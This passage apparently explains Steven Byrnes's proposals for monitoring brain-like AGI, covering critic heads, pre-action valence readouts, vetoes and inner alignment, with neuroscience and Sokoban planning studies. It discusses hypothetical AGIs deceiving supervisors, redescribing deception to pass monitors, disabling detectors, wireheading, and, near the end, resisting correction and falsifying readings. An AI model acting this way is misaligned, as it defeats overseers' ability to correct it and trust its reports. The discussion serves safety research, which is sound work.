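The heads may add little to the model's size or computation. Suppose the world model describes each thought with 10,000 numbers, and each head is a simple weighted sum of them. All 30,000 heads would need 300 million weights, or 0.03% of a trillion-weight model. Byrnes says it isn't impossible that a huge collection of heads would add only 1% to the computation. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) cites earlier work in which a mobile robot learned thousands of predictions accurately in real time. But those predictions were about the robot's own sensors, and simple heads may do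 badly on abstract words. Byrnes thinks the brain's valence head is much more accurate than its salivation head because it uses far more neurons.

A dictionary of heads would also reveal a thought's topic more readily than its purpose. "Deceive the supervisor" and "make sure nobody deceives the supervisor" would both activate the heads for "deceive" and "supervisor". Like a book's index, the record would help engineers find the thoughts they should examine more closely.

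### Where the labels come from

A sweetness head can learn from a taste sensor, but no sensor detects deception. So Byrnes suggests showing the AGI videos in which people have labelled the moments when each head should be active. After training, engineers would turn off the labels and freeze the heads. This would create two difficulties besides the first-person problem.

People can label only the lies they notice, so a critic head trained on their labels to detect deception would learn their mistakes. It would estimate whether a person would have called something deception, which is most likely to differ from actual deception when the deception is skillful.

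Freezing the heads could also make them less accurate over time. The world model would keep learning, so a pattern of activity that once meant "deception" might come to mean something else, but the frozen head would still respond to the old pattern. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might have to return to labelled videos now and then. Engineers could set aside some labelled examples and test the heads on them regularly, which would at least show when the heads had started to get familiar cases wrong.

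Disagreement between heads that usually agree would be another warning sign. Suppose the scores for "being helpful" and "doing what an ethical person might do" nearly always rise and fall together. If a new plan scores +0.9 on one and −0.7 on the other, the AGI has probably found a case its training didn't cover. Byrnes would also look for heads that report a wide range of possible scores instead of a confident prediction.

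### Combining the scores

Someone would still have to decide how the safety and task heads determine the AGI's overall valence. Byrnes thinks adding them up is probably a bad idea, because a high enough score on one head could make up for a terrible score on another. The numbers below are invented:

| Plan | Helpful | Harmless | Better solar cells | Sum | Sum with each score capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
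| Test a new coating | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Seize a rival's factory | 0.4 | −3 | 8 | 5.4 | −1.6 |

Simply adding the critic heads' scores favours seizing the factory. Capping each score at 1 prevents this, because extra solar cells add nothing once their score reaches the cap. Byrnes prefers something similar, with strongly diminishing returns and perhaps a minimum score that a plan must reach on every safety head.

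Limits like these can still let rare disasters through, because the heads predict averages. A plan that scores +1 for harmlessness 99% of the time and −50 the other 1% averages 0.49, so it would pass a minimum of 0.4. A separate head that predicts the chance of serious injury would make that risk visible.

Caps and minimums also make the total harder to divide among the drives. In the capped column, the solar-cell score adds 1 to the factory plan's total whether the score is 8 or 80. If the plan fails a minimum, no score on the other heads can make up for it. Engineers could still read every head and the human-written formula that combines them, but no single percentage would describe how much each drive contributed.

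Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a related design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent chooses actions by using a world model to find the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a situation has a built-in part and a learned part:

C(s) = ΣuᵢICᵢ(s) + ΣvⱼTCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic costs, ICᵢ, are fixed rules for things like pain or hunger, much like Byrnes's innate drives with the sign reversed. The trainable critics, TCⱼ, learn to predict future intrinsic costs. The agent plans using both, so changing a critic would directly change what it does, unlike in PPO.

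LeCun's formula doesn't pair each critic with one intrinsic cost, so engineers who wanted to trace a plan to a drive would have to add that pairing themselves. They would also have to record the weights u and v, because a module called the configurator adjusts them to suit the current task. Two situations could have the same scores on every head and still lead to opposite choices if the configurator had changed the weights. In Byrnes's design, by contrast, people write the rule for combining the heads and can inspect it.

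## Can a plan's evaluation be read before the agent acts?

An agent that plans has to score its options before it picks one, so engineers could briefly read the scores and step in before it acts. Engineers don't get this chance with a trained PPO actor, because it acts without using its critic.

### What an observer could record

In Byrnes's model, the gap between evaluating a plan and acting on it can be very short. Someone who likes the thought of opening the window may get up to do it a moment later. In an AI, engineers could lengthen the gap by delaying each action until a monitor had examined the plan behind it.

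Suppose the solar-cell AGI has just made a disappointing batch of cells. Its log might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Time | Thought | Valence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Report the low efficiency | −0.1 | The AGI drops the thought |
| 0.4 s | Measure the whole batch again | +0.2 | The thought stays briefly |
| 0.9 s | Measure only the best cells | +0.5 | The thought grows more detailed |
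| 1.6 s | Send the order to measure cells 3, 8 and 11 | +0.6 | The order waits for the monitor |

The order in the last row is suspicious because the earlier rows show that the AGI had considered an honest report and rejected it. On its own, the order would look innocent, since engineers measure individual cells all the time. A useful log would therefore keep the discarded thoughts, each critic head's output, and the outcome that the world model predicted, as well as the final plan.

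Longer plans give engineers more time to read the plan's evaluation before the AGI acts. If the AGI decided on Monday to mislead its supervisor on Friday, the engineers would have four days to notice. But the AGI could also change its mind on Thursday, so an earlier reading is a less certain guide to what it will do.

### Reading choices in brains

Rats sometimes pause at a fork in a maze and turn their heads back and forth before going on. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try out the options in its head, and there is some evidence that it does. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, note that researchers have linked these pauses to "sweeps", in which place cells for the path ahead fire while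 the rat is still at the fork.

The neuroscientist David Redish and his colleagues think that after each sweep predicts where a path leads, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rates that outcome according to what the rat currently needs. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes an experiment in which Stott and Redish recorded simultaneously from the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. While rats deliberated at a choice point, signs of an expected reward appeared in the ventral striatum before they appeared in the orbitofrontal cortex.

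So the rat's brain seems to contain both a predicted outcome and a rating before the rat moves. However, *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* points out that researchers know little about how the brain links an expected outcome to a particular action. An observer would need to understand that link to tell which plan a rating belonged to.

The pauses also become rarer with practice. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reviews experiments in which animals paused over hard decisions, such as when the maze was new or the rewards had changed, and stopped pausing once a simple routine was enough. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, Hasz and Redish (2018) gave rats two choices in each trial. According to their published correction, the rats paused less at the first choice as they repeated it. At the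 second choice, they paused more only when the first had led somewhere unexpected.

If an AGI worked like this, a monitor would have the most to read in unfamiliar situations and the least during routine work. That is better than the reverse, since unfamiliar situations worry engineers most. However, a harmful routine could get past the monitor. Pausing is also an imperfect sign of deliberation. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* cautions that the two may be related but not identical.

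A 2016 study by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis is probably the closest neuroscience has come to a valence readout of a decision. They reported that while a monkey chose between two options, activity in its orbitofrontal cortex alternated between patterns for the value of each option. They could follow this alternation during single choices, before the monkey responded, and it helped predict whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver.

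Still, knowing an agent's value estimates is different from knowing its choice. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues found in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) that the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex represents the two separately. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) concluded that value estimates in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex drive learning instead of choice, rather like PPO's critic.

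Researchers also disagree about where in the brain a choice appears first. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* reports that, in monkeys, a decoder could predict the choice from activity in the ventral striatum 240 milliseconds after the first offer appeared, and from activity in part of the prefrontal cortex after 316 milliseconds. These peaks in decoding were so brief that some may have been statistical noise. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that, in rats, activity related to the choice appeared in the orbitofrontal cortex before it appeared in a different part of the striatum. An AGI's engineers would not have to search for the critic, because they would know where they had put it.

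### Predicting purchases from brain scans

Brain scans can detect how much a person values something much earlier, before the person knows there will be a choice. *Attended and unattended products direct buying options using the same neural circuits* (Dias, 2010) describes an experiment in which Anita Tusche and colleagues showed pictures of cars to men who were interested in cars. Seventeen rated how attractive each car was, while 15 did a distracting task with the cars at the edge of their vision. None knew that the researchers would later ask which cars they would be willing to buy.

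A program then tried to predict the answers from the scans:

| Brain region | Men who rated the cars | Distracted men |
|---|---|---|
| Insula | 72% correct | 73% correct |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 73% correct | 76% correct |

It is impressive that the program did as well with the distracted men. But the men only said what they would buy, which can differ from what people actually buy.

In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues tested whether brain activity could predict real choices. They scanned 12 people as they looked at 20 consumer goods one at a time, and later had them choose between every possible pair, twice. The researchers predicted that each person would choose whichever item had produced more activity in the prefrontal cortex. They were right only 56% of the time overall, but 83% of the time for the pairs furthest apart in the ranking.

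Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, reanalysed these data and attributed more than 95% of the variation in their model to measurement error, although their method may overstate this share. Correcting for the error raised the success rate to only about 58%. Each item's price and Amazon rating predicted the choices better, at about 65%, and adding the scans to these raised the rate to about 70%.

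People switched between the two rounds on only 9.3% of pairs, so someone who knew their usual preferences perfectly could have predicted about 95% of their choices. Most of the gap between 56% and 95% therefore comes from poor measurement, whereas engineers could read an AGI's critic exactly. The scans do suggest that a value can exist before anyone asks for a decision. In *Neural predictors of purchases* (2007), adding brain activity from just before people decided whether to buy something also predicted purchases better than their reported preferences did alone.

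### Reading a machine's plan

The most direct evidence from machines comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. For *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four kinds of agent to play it. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no separate world model but behaves as though it plans, since it does better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA doesn't seem to plan.

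The researchers then trained separate networks to predict what each agent would do. One task was to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The other was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular blue square within five moves. The blue square had no effect on the game, so the agents had no reason to seek or avoid it.

A predictor given only MuZero's current position and action got all five actions right 40% of the time. When it was also given the line of play MuZero had explored most in its search, this rose to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, access to the networks' internal activity improved action predictions only moderately and didn't improve predictions of visits to the blue square.

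The 87% success rate is high, especially since MuZero plans again after every move and may change its plan. But it covers only five moves. If each move were equally hard to predict and the errors were independent, 87% over five moves would mean about 97% per move and about 25% over 50 moves. An AGI's plans could be far longer than 50 moves.

Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether DRC's internal activity contained plans or was just a convenient summary of the board. Bush and colleagues later made a DRC agent take a long route by editing its activity, which is good evidence that the activity contains plans. A plan may therefore be present even where a simple predictor makes little use of it.

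Another way to predict what an agent will do is to run it in a simulation. Chung and colleagues did this with DRC and IMPALA, using a learned world model as the simulation. The predictions were better than those from MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model was almost perfect and the agents always took their most probable action, so the simulation closely matched what the agents went on to do.

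The researchers then made the world model worse by shrinking it, making the agent's moves fail at random a quarter of the time, or showing the agent's position slightly wrong. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they came from plans than from simulations. An agent in a bad simulation meets strange situations and behaves strangely, whereas a planning agent can still follow a plan based on imprecise predictions of the future.

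Neither method was consistently better for predictions about the blue square. This matters because people care about the consequences of an AGI's actions as well as the actions themselves. In one example, the shrunken world model left out the blue square and let the agent push a box through a wall. The solar-cell AGI might plan to pour a lead solution down a drain when its world model doesn't include the stream the drain empties into. The engineers could then correctly predict that it would pour the solution, but see nothing in its plan about poisoning the stream.

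Engineers can reduce this problem by training the world model to predict things that don't matter to the agent. Chung and colleagues gave theirs extra training to reproduce the whole picture, including the blue square, and the agents played just as well.

This experiment shows that people can read a plan before the agent acts on it. It is weaker evidence that they can read the plan's *evaluation*, because the predictor saw the moves, positions and rewards that MuZero simulated and had to predict behaviour, not explain why MuZero preferred that line of play.

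### One plan, several scores

A plan's score can change while the agent is still deciding. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym appeals when thought of as a way to keep a resolution, but not when thought of as going to a loud, cold, smelly room. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he says this is probably all it means to have mixed feelings about going. An observer could therefore get opposite readings of the same plan at different moments.

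Averaging the readings wouldn't help predict the action, because the brain drops an unappealing thought of the plan and may try again later, while an appealing one can lead straight to action. Suppose a person thinks of going to the gym five times in an evening, and each time there is a 20% chance that they think of it in a way that makes them go. The chance that they go is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even though any single reading would probably be negative. This calculation leaves out the thought of staying on the sofa, which may be appealing too.

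The danger with an AGI is that a plan may look bad to it under most descriptions but good under one. "Deceive the supervisor" might score −0.7 while "spare the supervisor a confusing detail" scores +0.3, even though both involve sending the same message. Engineers who tested only the first description would be reassured, but the AGI would send the message when it thought of the second.

The most informative reading is therefore taken just before the action, on the thought that is about to cause it. A monitor that held back the message could also use the world model to predict what the supervisor would believe after reading it. If the world model is reasonably accurate, that prediction should be much the same under either description.

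Engineers could go further and allow a plan only if it scored well under every description they could think of. This would block most dangerous plans, but also a great many good ones. Surgery, for instance, could be blocked because it can be described as cutting someone open with a knife.

### Plans the agent will never carry out

A planning agent doesn't carry out most of the plans it considers. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, MuZero ran 100 simulations before each move. Similarly, a person simplifying an equation might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and move on. Byrnes uses this example to show that a negative-valence thought can be just a bad idea, without being unpleasant.

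A monitor that reacted to any dangerous thought would react constantly, because an AGI that writes safety procedures has to imagine accidents, and one that defends a computer network has to imagine attacks. Even a positive score wouldn't prove that the AGI meant to act, since it might like an imagined future without planning to bring it about. The monitor's alarm level should rise as a thought turns into definite steps, and be highest when the next step is an action.

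False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous plans are rare. Suppose an AGI makes 10,000 plans, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the safe plans, or about 500. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine, and a supervisor who checked them all would soon expect the next one to be false. Chung and colleagues also warn that people may respond badly to false alarms, for example by shutting down an agent that wasn't going to do anything unsafe.

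### Harms that drop out of the plan

The opposite mistake is to miss a danger because the AGI has stopped thinking about it. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says that people tend to think too little about why their hopeful plans might fail, because unappealing thoughts don't last.

Suppose the solar-cell AGI cares about people's safety and plans to heat a flammable solvent. The plan scores +0.5. The thought of a fire scores −0.8, so that thought disappears and the AGI returns to the plan without changing it. When the order to start heating reaches the monitor, the plan behind it doesn't account for a possible fire. The AGI could then cause an injury because it found injuries so unpleasant to think about that it didn't plan to prevent one.

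The earlier log would still show a very negative thought about the plan, followed by a return to the same plan. Engineers could program the monitor to look for this pattern and make the AGI consider the fire again before it acts. They would have to do this early on, because in the longer term, Byrnes thinks, the brain stops producing such thoughts, and the log would then contain no trace of them.

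Some very unpleasant thoughts, such as pain or anxious worries, do persist. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, a mechanism separate from valence. Engineers might build something similar into an AGI, so that a predicted injury would hold its attention until the AGI changed its plan. They would have to limit this mechanism carefully, or the AGI could end up worrying constantly and doing nothing else.

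### Signs that a preference is unclear

Even a reading taken at the right moment may be meaningless if the AGI's preferences don't really cover the plan. A simple program could watch for Byrnes's four warning signs of this without knowing what the AGI was thinking about. However, each sign can also have an innocent explanation (the examples and explanations here are not his):

| Warning sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
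|---|---|---|
| A critic head reports a wide range of possible scores | Harmlessness could be anywhere from −2 to +1 | The outcome depends on luck |
| Heads that usually agree give different answers | "Honest" scores +0.8 and "kind" scores −0.6 | The truth will hurt someone |
| The prediction error keeps changing sign | +0.4, then −0.5, then +0.3 | The AGI has ordinary mixed feelings |
| The world model settles on something it considers very improbable | The supervisor seems to be in two places at once | A video call is on two screens |

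The third sign seems the least reliable, because wavering may only mean that two options are about equally good. A person who can't decide whether to go to the gym would set it off even though they understand what going involves. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving through a virtual environment paused longer and turned back and forth more when an offer was close to the limit of what they would accept.

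For the first sign, engineers could train several copies of a head on different parts of the data. If all the copies predict the same wide range, the outcome probably depends on chance. If each copy is confident but they disagree, the AGI has probably met a case that its training didn't cover.

None of these signs would reveal a preference that is clear but wrong. If the solar-cell AGI has learned that getting caught lying is bad but lying itself isn't, an undetected lie will produce a steady positive score, with no disagreement and nothing improbable. The warning signs can show where a readout is unreliable, but a plan that triggers none of them may still be unsafe.

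### When in doubt, do nothing

The simplest response to a warning is to force the plan's valence negative, an option Byrnes describes, so that the AGI drops the plan. Nobody would have to work out what was wrong with it.

The drawback is that the AGI may end up doing nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider this dangerous in itself, except in situations such as an AGI being in charge of a burning aeroplane. He thinks early AGIs could be useful even if they sometimes froze, because they could still invent things, including safer AGIs. But nobody would keep paying for one that always froze, and its developers might relax its caution too much in trying to make it useful.

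A veto could also make the AGI more timid over time. In Byrnes's model, overriding the critic's guess also trains the critic. If the monitor vetoed a few plans to test new coatings because their outcomes were uncertain, the critic might learn to rate new coatings as bad, and the AGI would stop proposing them even when the outcome was clear. Engineers could avoid this by blocking the action without training the critic on the block.

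Reserving the veto for plans that are both uncertain and hard to undo would help. The AGI could then test an odd coating on one cell but not pour an unfamiliar chemical down the drain. Someone would still have to train a critic head to recognise what is hard to undo, and that head could be wrong too.

Alternatively, the monitor could pause the AGI and ask a person. In Byrnes's illustration, which he calls slightly silly, the monitor shuts down the AGI and prints out its neural activity. The programmers then work out what the AGI was thinking and assign the plan a value themselves. Byrnes doubts that they would have good enough tools to do this. Designers can look at a picture that an image classifier is unsure about, but they may have no similar way to inspect an AGI's half-formed plan.

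If the AGI wanted people to understand its plan, it could explain it, and its explanation would probably be much better than a printout. But Byrnes wanted the monitor partly as protection in case the AGI's motives had gone wrong, and a monitor that relies on the AGI to explain its plans honestly provides much less of that protection.

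## Would the readings stay trustworthy in a highly capable agent?

A highly capable AGI would come up with many new plans, and those are the hardest to judge. Suppose it proposes covering solar panels with an engineered microbe that eats dust, and the critic head for human norm violations predicts none. Byrnes considers whether people could trust that reading in a very powerful AGI, and concludes that this is essentially the problem of inner alignment.

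### Inner alignment, one head at a time

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes divides the task of giving an AGI the intended motives into two parts. Outer alignment means the built-in reward rules give high rewards when the AGI does what its designers want. Inner alignment means the critic's estimate of a plan agrees with the reward the plan would bring. An AGI needs both because, as *Reward Function Design* (2025) explains, an agent with a critic generally judges its long-term plans by the critic's estimates rather than by the reward rules.

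A norm head is a small critic that learned to predict one signal. It is right about the microbe only if its prediction matches the signal that the plan would trigger. Inner alignment is defined the same way, with "reward" in place of "norm signal". If engineers could guarantee a match for every plan, they could presumably use the same method on the main critic.

Byrnes expects a critic to be least reliable on new ideas. It has had no feedback on anything like a new plan, so it matches pieces of the plan to older thoughts. For example, the norm head might pass a plan that would fill people's lungs with spores because it responds to "cleaning", "microbe" and "solar panel", none of which ever led to a violation.

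Valence partly avoids this problem. If the critic wrongly scores the microbe plan at +0.9, the AGI will want to carry it out, and the reading correctly shows that it does. Engineers need an accurate critic to forecast a plan's results, but not to find out whether the AGI currently likes the plan. Still, readings on familiar plans may not show how the critic will score an unfamiliar one. To read that score, engineers would have to think of the plan before the AGI did, or catch it when the AGI considered it.

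Perfect accuracy would also be a problem. If the norm head learned from an automatic violation detector, a perfectly accurate head would predict no violation signal for a plan that starts by disabling the detector, because the detector would send none.

Byrnes describes the same dilemma for the main critic. If it predicts reward perfectly, it will give a very high score to hacking the reward system, which researchers call wireheading. If it doesn't, the AGI is inner-misaligned by definition. He suggests judging each change to the critic by whether it brings the AGI closer to what its designers intended, and preventing changes that don't, even if they improve its predictions. This is sensible, but engineers could then no longer check a head just by comparing its predictions with the signal that trained it.

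### Thoughts that score better than they deserve

An AGI chooses thoughts that score well, and some of them score well only because the critic has overrated them. Suppose every plan it considers is really worth 0, and the critic's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this is what happens to the plan that looks best:

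| Plans considered | Average score of the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +1.62 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | +2.43 | 0 |

The critic is equally accurate in all three rows. The AGI's favourite plan is more overrated in the lower rows only because the AGI searched through more plans.

Byrnes thinks the brain has a stronger version of this problem. The part that produces thoughts learns to produce ones with high valence, while the Thought Assessors learn to predict signals from the steering circuits. The search for high-valence thoughts therefore also selects for thoughts that distort the calculation of valence.

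He links this to motivated reasoning in people, where someone reaches a conclusion because they like it. A change of wording can be enough, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, gives the example of one cook who "seasoned" a dish with salt and another who "contaminated" it with nutmeg. An AGI could similarly get into the habit of thinking of inflated figures as "best-case estimates". It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because thoughts that score better tend to last longer.

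The brain has some protection against this. Byrnes once cried when his boss yelled at him, even though he very much didn't want to. The assessor for crying had learned from its own signal, and he couldn't directly overrule it. He does have some indirect influence, because he can bring on tears a little by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. A head's reading might therefore show something an AGI would prefer to hide, at least until the AGI found the right thoughts to change it. An AGI might also be able to edit its critic directly, which people can't do.

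Experience corrects some overrated thoughts, but only if the AGI carries out the plan and the bad result affects its reward. If nobody checks an inflated figure, nothing corrects the score.

### Heads for monitoring and heads for reward

The optimization pressure on a head depends on what its output affects. In Byrnes's proposal, safety heads help determine valence, while interpretability heads only produce a record. The AGI searches for thoughts with high valence, so it isn't directly searching for thoughts that produce a misleading record.

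Suppose the AGI has picked the plan its critic rates highest out of 1,000 worthless ones. On average, the critic overrates that chosen plan by 1.62. Engineers also have a monitoring head that estimates the same quantity, with errors just as large, but doesn't affect valence. If its errors are independent of the critic's, it will give the chosen plan an average score of 0, which is correct. But both heads use the same world model, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the monitoring head will overrate the plan by about 0.8 × 1.62 = 1.3 on average.

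Disconnecting a head from valence may therefore achieve little on its own. Engineers would also want the head to make different mistakes from the critic. They might do this by training it on different examples or giving it a different part of the world model as input.

The separation also weakens when people act on the readings. According to Byrnes, researchers usually fix an agent by watching what it does, changing the rewards or training if they don't like it, and trying again. Suppose engineers train 100 versions of an AGI, 20 of which are deceptive, and discard every version that a monitoring head flags. If the head correctly flags 18 and raises no false alarms, only two of the remaining 82 are deceptive. That is a big improvement, but the head missed those two, so running it again wouldn't help.

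Byrnes wants at least some of the heads to feed into the reward. He believes that rewards based only on visible behaviour always lead to badly misaligned AGIs, since such rewards can teach an AGI to avoid getting caught. So he wants rewards that also depend on what the AGI is thinking, which requires some way to read its thoughts.

He concedes that many plans of this kind will fail, and refers to a 2022 list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky worries that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. Engineers could use one honesty head in the reward and leave another out. If the first head's scores rose during training and the second's didn't, the AGI would probably be learning to score well on the first head without becoming more honest.

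Byrnes's evidence that separation helps is indirect. *Reward Is Not Enough* points out that the hypothalamus and brainstem, which calculate reward, seem to do little or no learning. If they learned to maximise a signal they calculated themselves, they could set it as high as possible. Other areas that help them, such as the amygdala, seem to learn from their own signals rather than from the main reward.

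This is a good reason not to train a head to maximise the reward it helps to calculate. It is not evidence that monitoring-only heads stay accurate, because the brain's assessors do influence valence. People also engage in motivated reasoning despite this separation. A direct test would be fairly simple in a game where researchers know the truth. They could train two copies of an agent with identical heads, let the head affect the reward in only one copy, and then compare the heads' accuracy.

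### Four objections to decoding the world model

Engineers who didn't trust the heads might want to check them against the world model itself. The four objections Byrnes added to his series in January 2026 still apply: some of the world model's entries may be impossible to describe, there would be millions of them, they would keep changing, and a company that kept pausing its AGI to study them would fall behind.

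He is happy to use interpretability research as part of a plan. Some people reply that a brain-like AGI would be easier to understand than a language model, but he considers this a distraction because all four difficulties would remain even if it were true.

The number of entries seems the least serious problem. At one minute each, ten million entries would take about 83 years of full-time work. A large company could afford to divide that among its staff, and other AIs could do much of it. Constant change is a worse problem, because some descriptions would be out of date before the staff finished.

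Critic heads avoid much of this work, but they too depend on a world model that keeps changing.

### Could a compact world model be screened?

Valentin Forch, a commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), was more optimistic about decoding the world model. Forch thinks human intelligence is special mostly because of perception, including the ability to form abstractions, and not because of reinforcement learning. On this view, a brain-like world model could be more compact than today's largest language models and closer to how people think, which would make it easier to decode.

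Forch also proposed separating the world model from the part that learns by reinforcement. Engineers could connect a possibly malicious policy to the world model and simulate what it would do. They would discard the policy if the simulations contained far more deaths than ordinary human behaviour causes, or strange distant effects unrelated to the goal. They could also set traps, known as honeypots, that tempt a bad policy to misbehave.

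Byrnes replied that being easier doesn't help unless someone has a workable plan. It might be "easier" to survive a 100 km asteroid than a 150 km one, but either would kill everyone. He asked Forch to imagine a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. A connection of strength 0.16209 between node 1984357 and node 9238572 might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know. An AI's plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes, and Byrnes asked how anyone would work out whether it would kill 200 million people.

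Byrnes also asked who would do the checking. He estimates that a person consults and edits their world model about five times a second, and an AGI running at human speed would presumably do the same, producing 432,000 thoughts a day. At one minute per thought, a person would need 300 days without a break to inspect one day's thinking. If an automatic filter passed on only one thought in a thousand, the inspection would take about seven hours. Inspection could therefore be practical, but only with a reliable filter, and Byrnes wanted to know how such a filter would work.

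Forch later replied that the plan isn't directly encoded in the world model. Even if that's right, each simulation would end in a pattern of unlabelled nodes, and someone would need to know which patterns meant that people had died. Critic heads could label these patterns, helping people recognise the consequences that Forch's method had simulated, though the heads might still be wrong about a future unlike anything in training.

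Part of the disagreement is about what the AI would be doing. Forch's main example was self-driving cars, for which a good model might need to predict the next 30 seconds. Byrnes had in mind AGIs that start companies and run them for 20 years without supervision. Screening seems quite promising for a self-driving car but much less so for an AGI running a company, because errors in the simulation would have years to build up and the AGI would keep learning throughout.

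### How long does a reading last?

An AGI can learn a fact without coming to want anything new, just as Byrnes can read about cocaine without coming to want it. It has to keep learning facts to be useful, but engineers could limit how much its desires change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls changing them too much "over-sculpting" and changing them too little "under-sculpting".

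Suppose an honest version of the solar-cell AGI gives "sending a figure that is too high" a value of −0.6 in March. A meter then develops a fault. Several times, the AGI sends a figure, realises that it was too high, and then gets a reward of 0.5 from a supervisor who hasn't noticed. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later rewards to consider, each report changes the value like this:

V ← V + 0.1(0.5 − V)

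The value turns positive after eight reports, so anyone relying on the March reading would wrongly think the AGI still dislikes sending inflated figures.

If these updates continue indefinitely, the AGI's desires will tend to increasingly match the reward rules, including their loopholes. For example, if the rules reward positive feedback from people, the AGI might kidnap their families to force them to give positive feedback. Individual readings would go out of date quickly, but engineers could at least study the rules to see how the values were likely to change.

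If the engineers instead freeze the value at −0.6, the number will stay fixed, but its meaning may change. The AGI could form a new concept with a neutral value, "best-case estimate", and send inflated figures under that description. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything is conscious, and no longer values human lives above rocks. Such a change could come from new beliefs alone, so the engineers might get no warning from a log of updates to the critic.

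People could easily miss the change in meaning. Byrnes points out that "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". People decide whether a strange future counts as flourishing by checking whether it seems good to them, so their answer seems right. The AGI's concept isn't connected to their feelings. An engineer who saw a plan score +0.9 for flourishing might assume the plan was good when it only resembled the AGI's earlier examples.

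One reader doubted that an AGI would handle unfamiliar cases so badly, since Anthropic's language model Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes admitted he might have been thinking about this part wrongly. But he credits the good behaviour of language models mainly to imitating human writing, and he expects such imitation to matter less in future AI.

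Freezing all desires early in training wouldn't be a good solution either, because it could preserve the wrong value. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react immediately when they catch it misleading them.

He suggests that the brain updates more selectively, using a learned model that recognises other people and updates only when someone is present. In his view, the model still responds when people think about an absent friend, but they don't learn from the friend's absence that betrayal is fine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he had overstated the link between pausing updates and being kind. Pausing alone produces things like phobias, whereas kindness depends on rewarding the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

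According to the same post, continuing the updates and stopping them both seem unacceptable. If forced to choose, Byrnes would mostly continue them, as happens in people. Engineers would then have to repeat their readings, and it would be better to do so after a set amount of learning than after a set amount of time. The honest AGI's value changed sign after eight reports, which might take a year or an afternoon.

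The AGI might also control how its own desires change. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. It might also edit its own learning rate. Readings would then stay valid for longer, but that is good only if the AGI has good values. An AGI with bad values would have the same reason to prevent people from correcting its values, and could try to falsify the readings that would alert people to the problem.

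Byrnes describes a "terrifying handoff" during training, from a stage when the AGI is too incompetent to interfere with how its values change to one when it could interfere and people have to hope it wants them to remain able to correct it. He doesn't think engineers can realistically make interference impossible for a very intelligent AGI that is determined to try. They would therefore need to look for a willingness to accept correction before the AGI could tamper with the readings, though its values might still change afterward.
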